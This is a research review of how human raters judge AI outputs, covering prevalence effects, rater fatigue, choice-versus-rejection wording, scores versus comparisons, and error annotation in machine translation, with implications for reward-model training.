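Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025), in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, tested what happens when people locate a possible target and then make a yes/no decision about it. Participants first clicked on the most T-like shape in a display, then reported whether it was a true T. They were less willing to identify a true T as one when true Ts were rare. In another experiment, participants watched clips of road traffic, clicked on the most hazardous location, and then said whether a driver would need to respond. They located the hazards equally well at both prevalence rates, but their yes/no answers showed the same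 effect of rarity.

A rater could do the equivalent of similarity search by marking the sentence most likely to be false in every answer, even one that seems fine. The rater would then mark a doubtful date instead of ignoring the doubt, but someone else would have to check it. If ten answers in a hundred each contain one false sentence, at least 90 of the 100 marked sentences will be true, however good the rater is. Becker and colleagues make the same objection about airports, where such a rule would flag an item in every harmless bag. A developer could use the marks to choose which sentences to check, but not as labels of error.

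Similarity search and preference questions both force a choice, but similarity search works because participants compare items with a target, and a preference question names no target. Participants had to look for something T-like, whereas a rater choosing the better answer may never consider whether a date is right. A rater who also believes that errors are rare has little reason to check. The closer equivalent is to ask which of two answers is more likely to contain a false statement, which keeps the forced choice and directs attention to errors.

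### Adding targets that people can find

Another remedy is to make targets less rare. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which contained a T. They added 50 displays in which the computer circled any target after the student responded. Some students saw these 50 displays in a single block, with a target in half of them. The others saw them scattered among the ordinary displays as "probe trials", with a target in every one. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary displays by similar amounts, without a noticeable rise in false alarms.

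The probes also made targets more common. With 50 extra targets, 75 of the 300 displays contained one, or 25% instead of 10%. In a later experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the feedback or from this higher rate, and concluded that people's sense of how common targets were mattered more. This fits the research showing that feedback can make people more or less cautious, depending on what it leads them to expect.

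But the benefit barely extended to other kinds of target. In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more its detection improved. Detection of a letter that never appeared in them did not improve, even though the students were searching for both letters in the same displays.

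Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the probes directed people's search without making it more thorough. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 letters, and 80% of the probes contained one of the two targets. Detection rose from 68% in the blocks without probes to 76% in the blocks with them. In both kinds of block, the students looked at about 17 of the 24 letters before deciding that a display contained no target, but they looked earlier at letters that resembled the more frequent target.

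Airport security uses a similar method, adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. But in breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice. Errors planted for raters would have to resemble those a model really makes. If the planted errors were all wrong dates, raters might find more wrong dates but no more invented quotations or faulty inferences.

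### Stopping after the first fault

When a text contains several faults, finding one makes people more likely to miss the next. Radiologists called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a reader who finds one abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking. Researchers now often call it "subsequent search misses", because people may keep searching and still overlook the second target. They may have used up some of their attention on the first, or started looking for more of the same kind.

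When raters find one error and miss others, the damage depends on what the developer asked them to record. If the question is whether an answer contains any error, one correct report settles it. The same is true when raters mark only the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. But if raters are asked to mark every faulty span, they may miss the second fault, and the reward model will then learn from that text as if a rater had checked and passed it. A preference judgment can also be wrong if the rater finds one error in each answer but misses three more in one of them.

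See recommends that inspectors search for one kind of defect at a time. A rater could likewise read an answer once for false statements and again for missing information. This takes longer and may not work as well for prose, but the rater would at least not stop looking for one kind of fault after finding an obvious fault of another kind.

### From pictures to prose

None of these experiments involved finding false claims in written answers, and direct evidence from proofreading, fact-checking or content review appears to be scarce. Shalev remarks that a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence but harder in a long text. This is a plausible illustration of vigilance, but it isn't a measurement. Spelling mistakes are also easier to find than factual errors, because anyone who can spell the word can recognize the mistake from the text alone.

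The half-hour decline in Mackworth's test may not apply directly to raters, because his signals lasted only a moment, whereas a rater can reread a sentence. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical screening, where an image stays in view until the expert moves on. The National Research Council chapter also reports conflicting results for complex tasks. Some studies found a faster decline than in simple tasks, while others found little or no decline over several hours, although people still missed many signals throughout. Rating is complex and often relies on memory, for instance when a claim in the last paragraph contradicts one in the first, so laboratory results don't clearly predict how quickly raters would tire.

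The greatest difference between visual search and checking prose is that raters can't spot many errors in prose without knowing the subject. In the eye-tracking experiment, students missed 32% of the targets in the blocks without probes. They never looked at the target in about 18% of the displays that had one, and in another 14% they looked straight at the target, a T or an O, but didn't report it. A rater who reads the whole of a short answer will look at every word, so most misses will be of this second kind. Someone who doesn't know when the Suez Canal opened can read the wrong year, "1859", carefully and not notice the error. Breaks, probes and similarity search can affect where people look and what they are willing to report, but to catch an error like this the rater needs expertise or time to look up the date.

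The research proposals used by Levari and colleagues resemble a written answer more closely than any other material in this literature. Participants read the proposals and judged whether they were ethical, and they reported more borderline cases as clearly unethical ones became rare. No reference work settles disputed ethical cases, so the result is more relevant to labels such as "misleading" or "harmful" than to errors such as wrong dates. It is an open question whether readers checking facts without feedback would also report more borderline cases as clear errors became rare.

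The low-prevalence effect also complicates the case for asking raters about each sentence separately, because a much smaller share of their decisions then involve a fault. If every answer has 20 sentences and a fifth of answers contain one false sentence, only 1% of sentences are false. For a rater with *d'* = 1, the criterion that maximizes correct labels rises from 1.4 for whole answers to 4.6 for sentences. A rater using the higher criterion would flag almost nothing and be right 99% of the time. Real raters wouldn't go that far, because people usually adjust their criterion less than would maximize correct labels. But a developer who scores raters by how many sentences they label correctly would still reward them for missing nearly every false one.

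## Whether the wording of the question changes the judgment

Asking raters "Which is worse?" and reversing the labels may not produce the same data as asking "Which is better?" Since 1993, psychologists have tested whether this kind of rewording changes everyday decisions, with conflicting results. Very few studies have tested the wording of the questions used to train AI systems.

### Choosing and rejecting

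In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked some people to choose one of several options and others to reject one. In one problem, 170 participants imagined serving on the jury in a divorce custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, lots of work-related travel and minor health problems. Some participants said which parent they would award sole custody, and the others said which parent they would deny it.

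| | Award custody | Deny custody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 36% | 45% | 81% |
| Parent B | 64% | 55% | 119% |

Most people asked to award custody chose Parent B, and so did most people asked to deny it. Shafir called an option like Parent B, with marked strengths and weaknesses, "enriched", and one like Parent A "impoverished". If the wording made no difference, the share of people choosing an option and the share rejecting it would add up to about 100%. In all eight of his problems, which included vacations, lotteries and ice cream flavors, the enriched option's total was between 110% and 125%.

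Shafir's explanation, the compatibility hypothesis, is that people look for reasons that fit the question, so they give more weight to merits when choosing and to defects when rejecting. Like Parent B, the polished Suez answer has both, since its prose is attractive but its date is wrong. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.3 prefers the polished answer to the plain one, but the two tie at a weight of 0.4. If asking for the worse answer raised the weight above 0.4, the same rater would reject the polished answer.

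A shift as large as the one in the custody problem would change what a reward model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the "award" percentages give Parent B a reward 0.58 higher than Parent A's. If denying one parent counts as choosing the other, the "deny" percentages make Parent B's reward 0.20 lower. Reward models trained separately on the two sets of labels would therefore rank the parents in opposite orders.

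### What the replications leave standing

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight original problems to 1,026 online workers. Two lottery problems gave results like Shafir's, two others gave the opposite result, and four showed no effect. The average effect was −0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with more than 0.3 in the original. In the custody problem, the percentages choosing and rejecting Parent B added up to 101.8%. According to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a page that lists attempts to repeat the study, the Many Labs 2 project found a small effect in the opposite direction in 2018.

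Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that people now understood the descriptions differently than in 1993. They asked 172 people to rate each trait from −5 to 5. Parent A's traits, which had seemed neutral in the original pilot tests, now averaged between 1.2 and 2.6. Shafir and Cheek then used the current ratings to write two new versions of the problem. Parent B received 71% of the awards and 57% of the denials in one version, with 552 participants, and 67% and 52% in the other, with 564. The effect therefore still occurs, but only with suitable options, and nobody has established which pairs of model answers would be suitable.

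The cause is also in dispute. In 1997 Wedell proposed that people feel a greater need to justify choosing than rejecting, so the difference between two options counts for more when they choose. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that this idea, called accentuation, fitted their data. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) says the same pattern could also arise because rejecting is harder and people therefore do it less reliably. Suppose 70% of people prefer Parent B and choose Parent B when asked to choose. If the harder task of rejecting lowers the share of answers favoring Parent B to 60%, the other 40% reject Parent B. The 70% who choose Parent B and the 40% who reject Parent B add up to 110%, even though nobody has given defects any extra weight.

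If people give defects more weight when rejecting an answer, developers who ask raters for the worse answer should catch more answers that are polished but false. If people are merely less reliable when rejecting, the same question would produce noisier labels and catch fewer of those answers.

Ganzach argues that accentuation explains the evidence better than compatibility does, and that no study built on Shafir's design supports compatibility over accentuation. But his review doesn't cover Shafir and Cheek's new versions, and the result of one of them is hard to explain by noise. Noise can pull a 71% preference for Parent B down towards 50%, but not below it, and only 43% of the people asked to deny custody favored Parent B. Shafir and Cheek think simple response errors also contribute to such results, but errors could produce this one only if two thirds of the people asked to deny custody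 had named the parent they wanted to award it to.

Ganzach proposes testing enriched options that are less attractive overall, because the two explanations predict opposite results for them. One of Shafir's problems, about two political candidates, comes close to this test. In 1993, 21% of participants asked to choose voted for the enriched candidate, and 8% of those asked to reject kept that candidate, as compatibility predicts. In the replication, the figures were 9% and 29%, as accentuation predicts. The candidates' traits may also have changed in meaning over the years, so this contrast doesn't settle which explanation is right.

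### Changing only the question in a feedback study

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed only the wording of a preference question. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for collecting coins or reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. One group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A path that picks up a coin can have the better immediate outcome even if heading straight for the destination would have been the better decision.

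Each group had nine people, and all three groups judged the same pairs. Asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift (*p* < 0.05) towards the path that had earned more points so far. Asking about decision-making produced a smaller, non-significant shift. The tests compared individual judgments rather than people, so one or two unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

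The team also trained reward models on the labels and worked out the best way to drive according to each model. Labels from each reworded question led to near-optimal driving more often than labels from the plain question. In this simple setting, the wording affected a trained system as well as the labels.

A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, with ten people per question. Neither new wording significantly moved judgments in the intended direction. One wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly moved their answers towards the path with better decisions. Teaching people to calculate the quantity they should judge by had a clearer effect than rewording the question, at least when they judged paths in the game they had trained on.

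In these experiments, participants could work out the value of each path from known rules. None of the wordings contrasted merits with defects, so the results show only that wording can matter and that its effect can be small and hard to predict.

### Scores and comparisons that disagree

Evidence about written answers comes from changing the task from scoring answers one at a time to comparing them, which is a larger change than rewording the question. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 workers score answers from 1 to 7 and 13 others compare the same answers in pairs. Both groups had similar instructions about quality and could declare ties. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The table compares the two groups' judgments on 500 pairs.

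| Result of the scores and the comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer ahead in both | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one but not the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite answers ahead | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scores and comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners much less often, although this happened in a third of the pairs where both picked a winner. Agreement was still poor, at 41% of pairs, compared with about 33% if the scores and comparisons had been unrelated but had produced the same number of ties and wins.

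Different people did the two tasks, so some of the mismatch between scores and choices is ordinary disagreement between raters. The team also had raters score both answers side by side, and these scores disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of pairs. Both sets of scores used the same scale, so switching from scores to choices can't be the only cause of the mismatch. Seeing the other answer may have changed the judgments, or the scores may have been unreliable.

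It is also unclear which method makes raters care more about accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, people scored dense answers higher but favored accuracy when comparing answers. But in an example in the main text, raters who compared answers preferred the denser one, while raters who scored them marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

Language models that act as judges show similar conflicts. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a judge can prefer the answer it scored lower when it compares two directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, but nearly always picked a winner when asked to compare. Its choices were right 66% of the time when the answers were close in quality and 94% when they were far apart, so it could detect differences that its scores did not show.

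Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human ones. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared answers directly, Alpaca-7B alone won 33.9% of the time, the picks based on scores won 39.2%, and the picks based on comparisons won 45.1%. When people scored the answers separately, the picks based on scores improved on Alpaca-7B by 5 points and the picks based on comparisons by 4.3.

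With 553 test questions, a gap of 0.7 points is too small to show which method is better. Training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when people also judged the results by comparison. A developer who asks raters the same kind of question in training and testing may therefore overestimate how much training on their answers improved the model.

### Judgments formed on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many raters have no settled preference for a question to reveal. They draw on research showing that people answer survey questions about which they have no opinion, and that they build preferences from whatever the question brings to mind. In experiments from 1971, for example, people chose one option but gave a higher number to the one they had rejected. If raters form their judgments while answering, changing the question would change the judgment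 itself.

The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored model answers, and the same person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a request was. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

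The team examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had scored the same answer inconsistently. They classified 57% as having no real preference behind them and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, these percentages don't show how common either problem is among all ratings.

Both datasets contain scores rather than choices between answers, but choices can evidently be unstable too, particularly when the answers seem close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

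Reward models already allow for inconsistency, as defenders of current practice can point out. The Bradley-Terry formula treats an answer that people choose 75% of the time as moderately better, whatever the reason for the other 25%, and more elaborate models can allow some raters to be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can work for constructed preferences, but they argue that the inconsistency isn't random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

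Part of that finding could arise because someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent raters also aren't necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Their argument applies more to whether a wrong date in the polished Suez answer outweighs its good prose than to whether the date is right. Many raters will never have weighed a factual error against good prose, so the wording of the question could influence how they decide.

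### Errors against preferences

No published experiment appears to have given raters the same model answers and randomly told some to find the errors and others to pick the better answer. Some studies have added an error checklist before an overall score, and some developers have asked which answer is more harmful, but neither approach compares those two instructions.

A direct test would use pairs of answers in which one contains a known false statement. Raters would see both answers and be randomly assigned one of three questions: which is better, which is worse, or which is more likely to contain a false statement. Comparing responses to the first two questions would show whether choosing the worse answer makes people weigh defects more heavily or just judge less reliably. Responses to the third would show how much more often raters pick out the faulty answer when told to judge only accuracy.

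Such a test would be cheap. A developer would need about 1,500 independent judgments per question to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in how often raters identify the sound answer. Testing all three questions would cost about $7,400 at the $1.65 per item that Wu and colleagues paid.

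## Overall scores and error checks on the same texts

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the closest published comparison of the two tasks. One group of crowdworkers scored model outputs for overall quality, and a separate group checked the same outputs for errors. Machine translation researchers have made similar comparisons on a larger scale, often with professional raters, and their results help separate the effect of the question asked from the effect of who answers it.

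### Scoring and checking the same outputs

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. Scorers rated each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Error-checkers answered ten yes/no questions about each text, covering factual errors, changes to information in the request, self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance, wrong formatting, refusal of a reasonable request, bad grammar, harmful content, and posing as a person. Both groups saw two texts at a time, so differences between their judgments can't be due to how many texts they saw at once. But the scorers never had to choose between the two texts, so their scores measure preferences only indirectly.

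To find out which errors the scorers had penalized, the team fitted a regression that predicts an output's overall score from the errors the other group reported in it. Refusal lowered scores the most, far more than factual errors or changes to the request's information did. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of outputs.

The regression can't show whether factual errors counted for so little because the scorers didn't notice them or because they didn't mind them. The error-checkers' reports were also imperfect, which can make the regression underestimate the penalty for an error. Suppose 20% of outputs contain a factual error and the error-checkers flag 5%. If every flag is right, 100% of the flagged outputs and 16% of the others are wrong, and the estimated penalty is 84% of the true one. If half the flags are wrong, 50% of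 the flagged outputs and 18% of the others are wrong, and the estimate falls to 32% of the true penalty.

Some of the errors that checkers reported were probably not real. The team had included outputs that the same model had written for a different request. These outputs were off topic but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told checkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Checkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall impression of a text and more readily believe it contains errors if they dislike it.

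### Errors in a confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group reported a factual error.

| Style the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
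|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary outputs and a tenth of those in assertive ones. They also ranked the three styles by number of errors in the opposite order from the team. The cautious outputs had the fewest errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported the most errors in them. The correct statement "I think the canal may have opened in 1869" could therefore draw more error reports than the false statement "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." Training a model on such reports would reward confident wording, even though the crowdworkers were asked only about facts.

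Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs. They were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. The evidence that crowdworkers missed most factual errors in ordinary and assertive outputs is much stronger than the evidence for the exact effect of tone.

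Individual crowdworkers may have done better than the table suggests. About four people checked each output, and the team took the majority verdict, counting a tie as half an error. If each person independently catches 30% of factual errors, this method would count only 22% of them. A developer who wants to find errors would do better to follow up every report, even if only one person made it, though this would also produce more false alarms.

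The error-checkers had advantages over the scorers. The team paid them £0.60 for each pair of outputs, twice what the scorers got, and told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the median rater earned more than £13 an hour, which means spending under three minutes on each pair. In that time an error-checker had to read the request and both outputs, look up any doubtful facts and, in the second experiment, answer seven questions about each output. With so little time, the instruction to look things up may have made little difference.

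Overall scores were also higher for text that sounded more confident. Across outputs, they correlated at 0.68 with other crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness. This could mean that confidence impresses people or that better answers sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may therefore make models more assertive. Their evidence is that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the models differ in size and training data, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though by a different method. The team calls this evidence preliminary and says a proper test would start from equivalent models.

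### Scores given after an error check

The error-checkers also gave each output an overall score after checking it. For almost every kind of error, these scores followed the reported errors more closely than the scorers' did. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that looking for particular errors makes people give them more weight afterwards. But the link would be somewhat closer even without priming. An error-checker who wrongly believes a statement is false will both report an error and lower the score, while a scorer may not share the mistake.

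The error-checkers gave only slightly lower scores than the scorers, averaging 3.59 points against 3.65 across the four models and the human writers. But the two groups ranked different models first. The scorers put Falcon 40B slightly ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76, while the error-checkers put MPT ahead by 3.77 to 3.66. The error-checkers also found that Falcon had changed information from the request in 8% of its outputs, compared with 3% for MPT. The differences in scores are small, but they are in the direction expected from priming.

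### Professionals and crowdworkers in translation

Researchers have spent two decades comparing ways to judge machine translation, largely through WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. Checking a translation for errors is easier in one respect than checking a general-knowledge answer, because the original text is on the screen and a rater who knows both languages has no facts to look up.

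Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error in translations from WMT's 2020 competition. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a rater highlights each error, names its type and calls it major or minor. The researchers counted most major errors as five points and most minor ones as one. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, including two or three by people. Crowdworkers and a different group of professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6, without marking errors.

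Readers can use the published rankings to compare each method with professional error marking. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the ten sets in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Method | Ratings per passage | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's official scores, 0 to 100 | Under 1 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowdworkers' scores, 0 to 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
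| Professionals' scores, 0 to 6 | 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Professionals who only gave scores ranked the sets of translations in almost exactly the same order as professionals who marked errors. Crowdworkers answered the same question on the same scale but, for Chinese, produced a very different order. Their scores also differed much less between sets. In English to German, their averages for the best and worst sets were 0.46 points apart, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. Three ratings instead of one would make the professionals' order more stable but wouldn't widen the gaps between their averages.

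Crowdworkers seem to give higher ratings to translations that are easy to check. For one of the German sets, linguists had reworded a human translation as freely as they could. Both groups of professionals ranked it third of ten, ahead of every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it fifth, and WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations.

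The two methods agreed less about individual passages than about whole systems. For single passages, the correlation between the professionals' scores and error marks was only about 0.5. Some of this disagreement must come from using different professionals, who would have differed even if they had all given scores. Averaging over more than a thousand passages removes most of the disagreement from a ranking. But a reward model learns from judgments of individual answers, so the two methods could train different models even though their rankings agree almost perfectly.

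Professionals who mark errors apply different standards even after training in the same scheme. Six translators marked similar amounts of Chinese-to-English translation from the same systems, and their average penalties ranged from 3.50 points for the most lenient to 6.27 for the strictest.

### Marking errors and then scoring

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested a method that combines the two tasks. Raters highlight each error and label it major or minor, without naming its type, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The team tested it on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human, with bilingual speakers as raters in one round and translators in another. They also ran MQM again with ten professionals, and compared all the results with MQM marks that WMT had already collected.

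The bilingual speakers' scores and the new MQM marks each ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's marks, so the cheaper method ranked systems as well as the expensive one. WMT's plain scores, from raters who hadn't marked errors, did worse. This seems to favor looking for errors first, but different people gave the plain scores, and Kocmi and colleagues did not collect new ones.

The advantage of error marking disappears for single passages. Correlations with WMT's marks were low for all three methods, at 0.21 for plain scores, 0.19 for the new MQM marks, and 0.23 to 0.25 for scores given after highlighting.

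The number of errors marked depended heavily on who marked them. Under the same instructions, the bilingual speakers highlighted 0.45 errors per passage and the translators 1.00. The ten MQM professionals marked 0.53, while WMT's professionals had marked 3.37 in the same passages. WMT's professionals had also marked 93% of what the bilingual speakers highlighted, but the speakers highlighted only 29% of what WMT's professionals marked. If WMT's marks are right, the speakers missed many errors but rarely highlighted correct text. However, any overlap counted as a match and WMT's marks covered a lot of text, so some matches could be coincidental.

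Highlights can also leave out errors that a rater has noticed, so a developer who keeps only the highlights can lose information. To check attention, the team replaced part of some translations with random words. Raters using the mixed method highlighted the random words only 56% of the time, yet they scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time. Professionals using MQM marked the random words more often, 76% of the time, but they penalized the damaged version more heavily than the original in only 78% of cases.

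The scores also show how raters weigh errors against each other. The formula that best predicts a rater's score from their own highlights counts a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one, close to the five-to-one ratio that Freitag and colleagues chose. Even with a good formula, totals calculated from the highlights agreed less well with WMT's marks than the raters' scores did.

The median time raters spent on a passage, averaged over raters, was 34 seconds with the mixed method and 49 seconds with MQM. MQM professionals also earned twice as much per hour, so each passage cost nearly three times as much to mark. Two raters' scores for the same passage agreed better with the mixed method (correlation 0.48) than with MQM (0.28), though the two sets of MQM marks came from different software. When the MQM professionals repeated the work two months later, only 29% of their marks overlapped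 with their own earlier ones.

WMT has since adopted the mixed method for its general translation competition, as *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) notes. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 highlighted errors in the 2026 results, none labeled by type. Using data from 70 language pairs, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still finds that people have particular trouble with detailed MQM marking. In some languages and subjects, a language model agreed with a human rater more often than two human raters agreed with each other.

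### The same people asked different questions

When different groups of raters answer different questions, a difference in their answers could come from the questions or from the people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by having the same 33 graduate students rate chatbot replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choose between the same replies in pairs, with "no preference" allowed. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs.

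The students agreed only slightly more when comparing answers than when rating them separately, although developers often prefer comparisons because they expect more agreement. Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when choosing the better answer and on 54% when the verdict came from their separate ratings. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings.

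A student's choice matched that same student's ratings on 60% of pairs. In another 12% the two favored opposite replies, and in the rest only one of them was a tie. The 60% agreement is higher than the 41% that Bansal and colleagues found when different people did the two tasks, but it is still low. Two students doing the same task disagreed about as often as one student's choice and ratings did. No student repeated a task, so some of the mismatches between a student's choice and ratings may reflect inconsistency rather than the change of question.

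Neither of the students' tasks asked them to find errors. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compares finding errors with picking the better translation. Three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and said which of the two was better without marking errors. The first two methods differ only in how many translations are in view, and the last two differ only in the question asked. The table shows how often two methods gave the same verdict on a pair of translations, averaged over Chinese-to-English and English-to-German.

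| Methods compared | What changed | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate marking and side-by-side marking | Number of translations in view | 63.5% |
| Side-by-side marking and preference | The question | 62.8% |
| Separate marking and preference | Both | 55.4% |

Showing raters a second translation changed their verdicts about as much as dropping the search for errors did. If a study compares error reports on single answers with preferences between two answers, half of any difference could therefore come from showing raters two answers instead of one.

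The three methods agreed on which system was better in nine of ten pairs, and the difference in the tenth was too small to be statistically significant. In two of the five Chinese-to-English pairs, the preference question showed a clear difference (*p* < 0.001) where separate error marking did not (*p* = 0.28 and 0.21). Preferences cost about a third less than separate marking, by the team's estimate, but they produced more ties and did not show what was wrong.

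Marking translations side by side produced the highest agreement between translators and made each translator more consistent. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, translators marked it identically 24% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67% of the time when they saw them together. They also reported more major errors of meaning in that language pair when marking side by side. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages and found that many of these errors had gone unmarked before. Seeing a correct translation next to a faulty one seems to have made the error easier to notice, as it would if one gave a date as 1859 and the other as 1869.

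These translators mark errors for a living, so they may look for errors whatever they are asked. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether crowdworkers would notice as many errors when asked only for a preference. The separate marking also took place a year before the rest, for another project, so practice may explain some of the change.

Later work has supported part of this. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators highlighted errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored them, with one to four translations on the screen. Showing three translations instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54 and the average gap between two people's scores from 20 points to 17. But the translators highlighted fewer errors per passage, 1.5 instead of 1.9, and were no more consistent with their own earlier scores. Without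 a list of the true errors, it is unclear whether they raised fewer false alarms or missed more errors. Showing a strong translation next to another lowered the other's score by only about half a point out of 100. WMT (2026) planned to use side-by-side evaluation in that year's competition.

### When a list of errors is the wrong measure

A translation can be free of errors and still be dull. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published human translations of literature with machine translations. When students marked errors, nearly 60% of the human translations scored no better than the machine ones. When raters picked the best and worst of several versions, they identified the human translation 80% to 100% of the time. If the published translations really are better, as the comparison assumes, picking the best and worst was more accurate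 than marking errors.

Readers' preferences are also an imperfect measure of translation quality. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), 15 keen readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages. They couldn't reliably tell which version was human, and they tended to prefer the one they believed was.

Error marks and overall scores can agree even in literature. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), professionals gave both for 16 systems, and the same method of revising translations came first on both measures. Some agreement was to be expected, because the same people supplied the marks and the scores. A wrong date in a chatbot answer is an error however well the sentence reads, so error lists are better suited to checking facts than to judging novels, provided that raters can recognize the errors.

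### Expertise, time and looking things up

Rater expertise made the largest difference measured in these studies. When Freitag and colleagues kept the question and the scale the same, professionals separated good translations from bad ones far more clearly than crowdworkers did. Among professionals, marking errors instead of giving overall scores hardly changed the ranking. No comparable study has had crowdworkers and experts both score and check the same chatbot answers. Crowdworkers missed many errors in Hosking and colleagues' study, reporting a rate of 4.3% compared with the team's 20.3%, but the team may have found more because they knew more, took longer or looked more things up.

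Raters who are given the facts don't always use them. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowdworkers compared short summaries with the descriptions they were based on and highlighted anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed an attention check. Experts examined 20 highlights of each type and found no real error in slightly over half. These crowdworkers mostly reported too many errors, whereas Hosking and colleagues' error-checkers mostly missed them. This may be partly because Hosking and colleagues kept only majority verdicts, which removes many false alarms raised by only one rater, but also correct reports.

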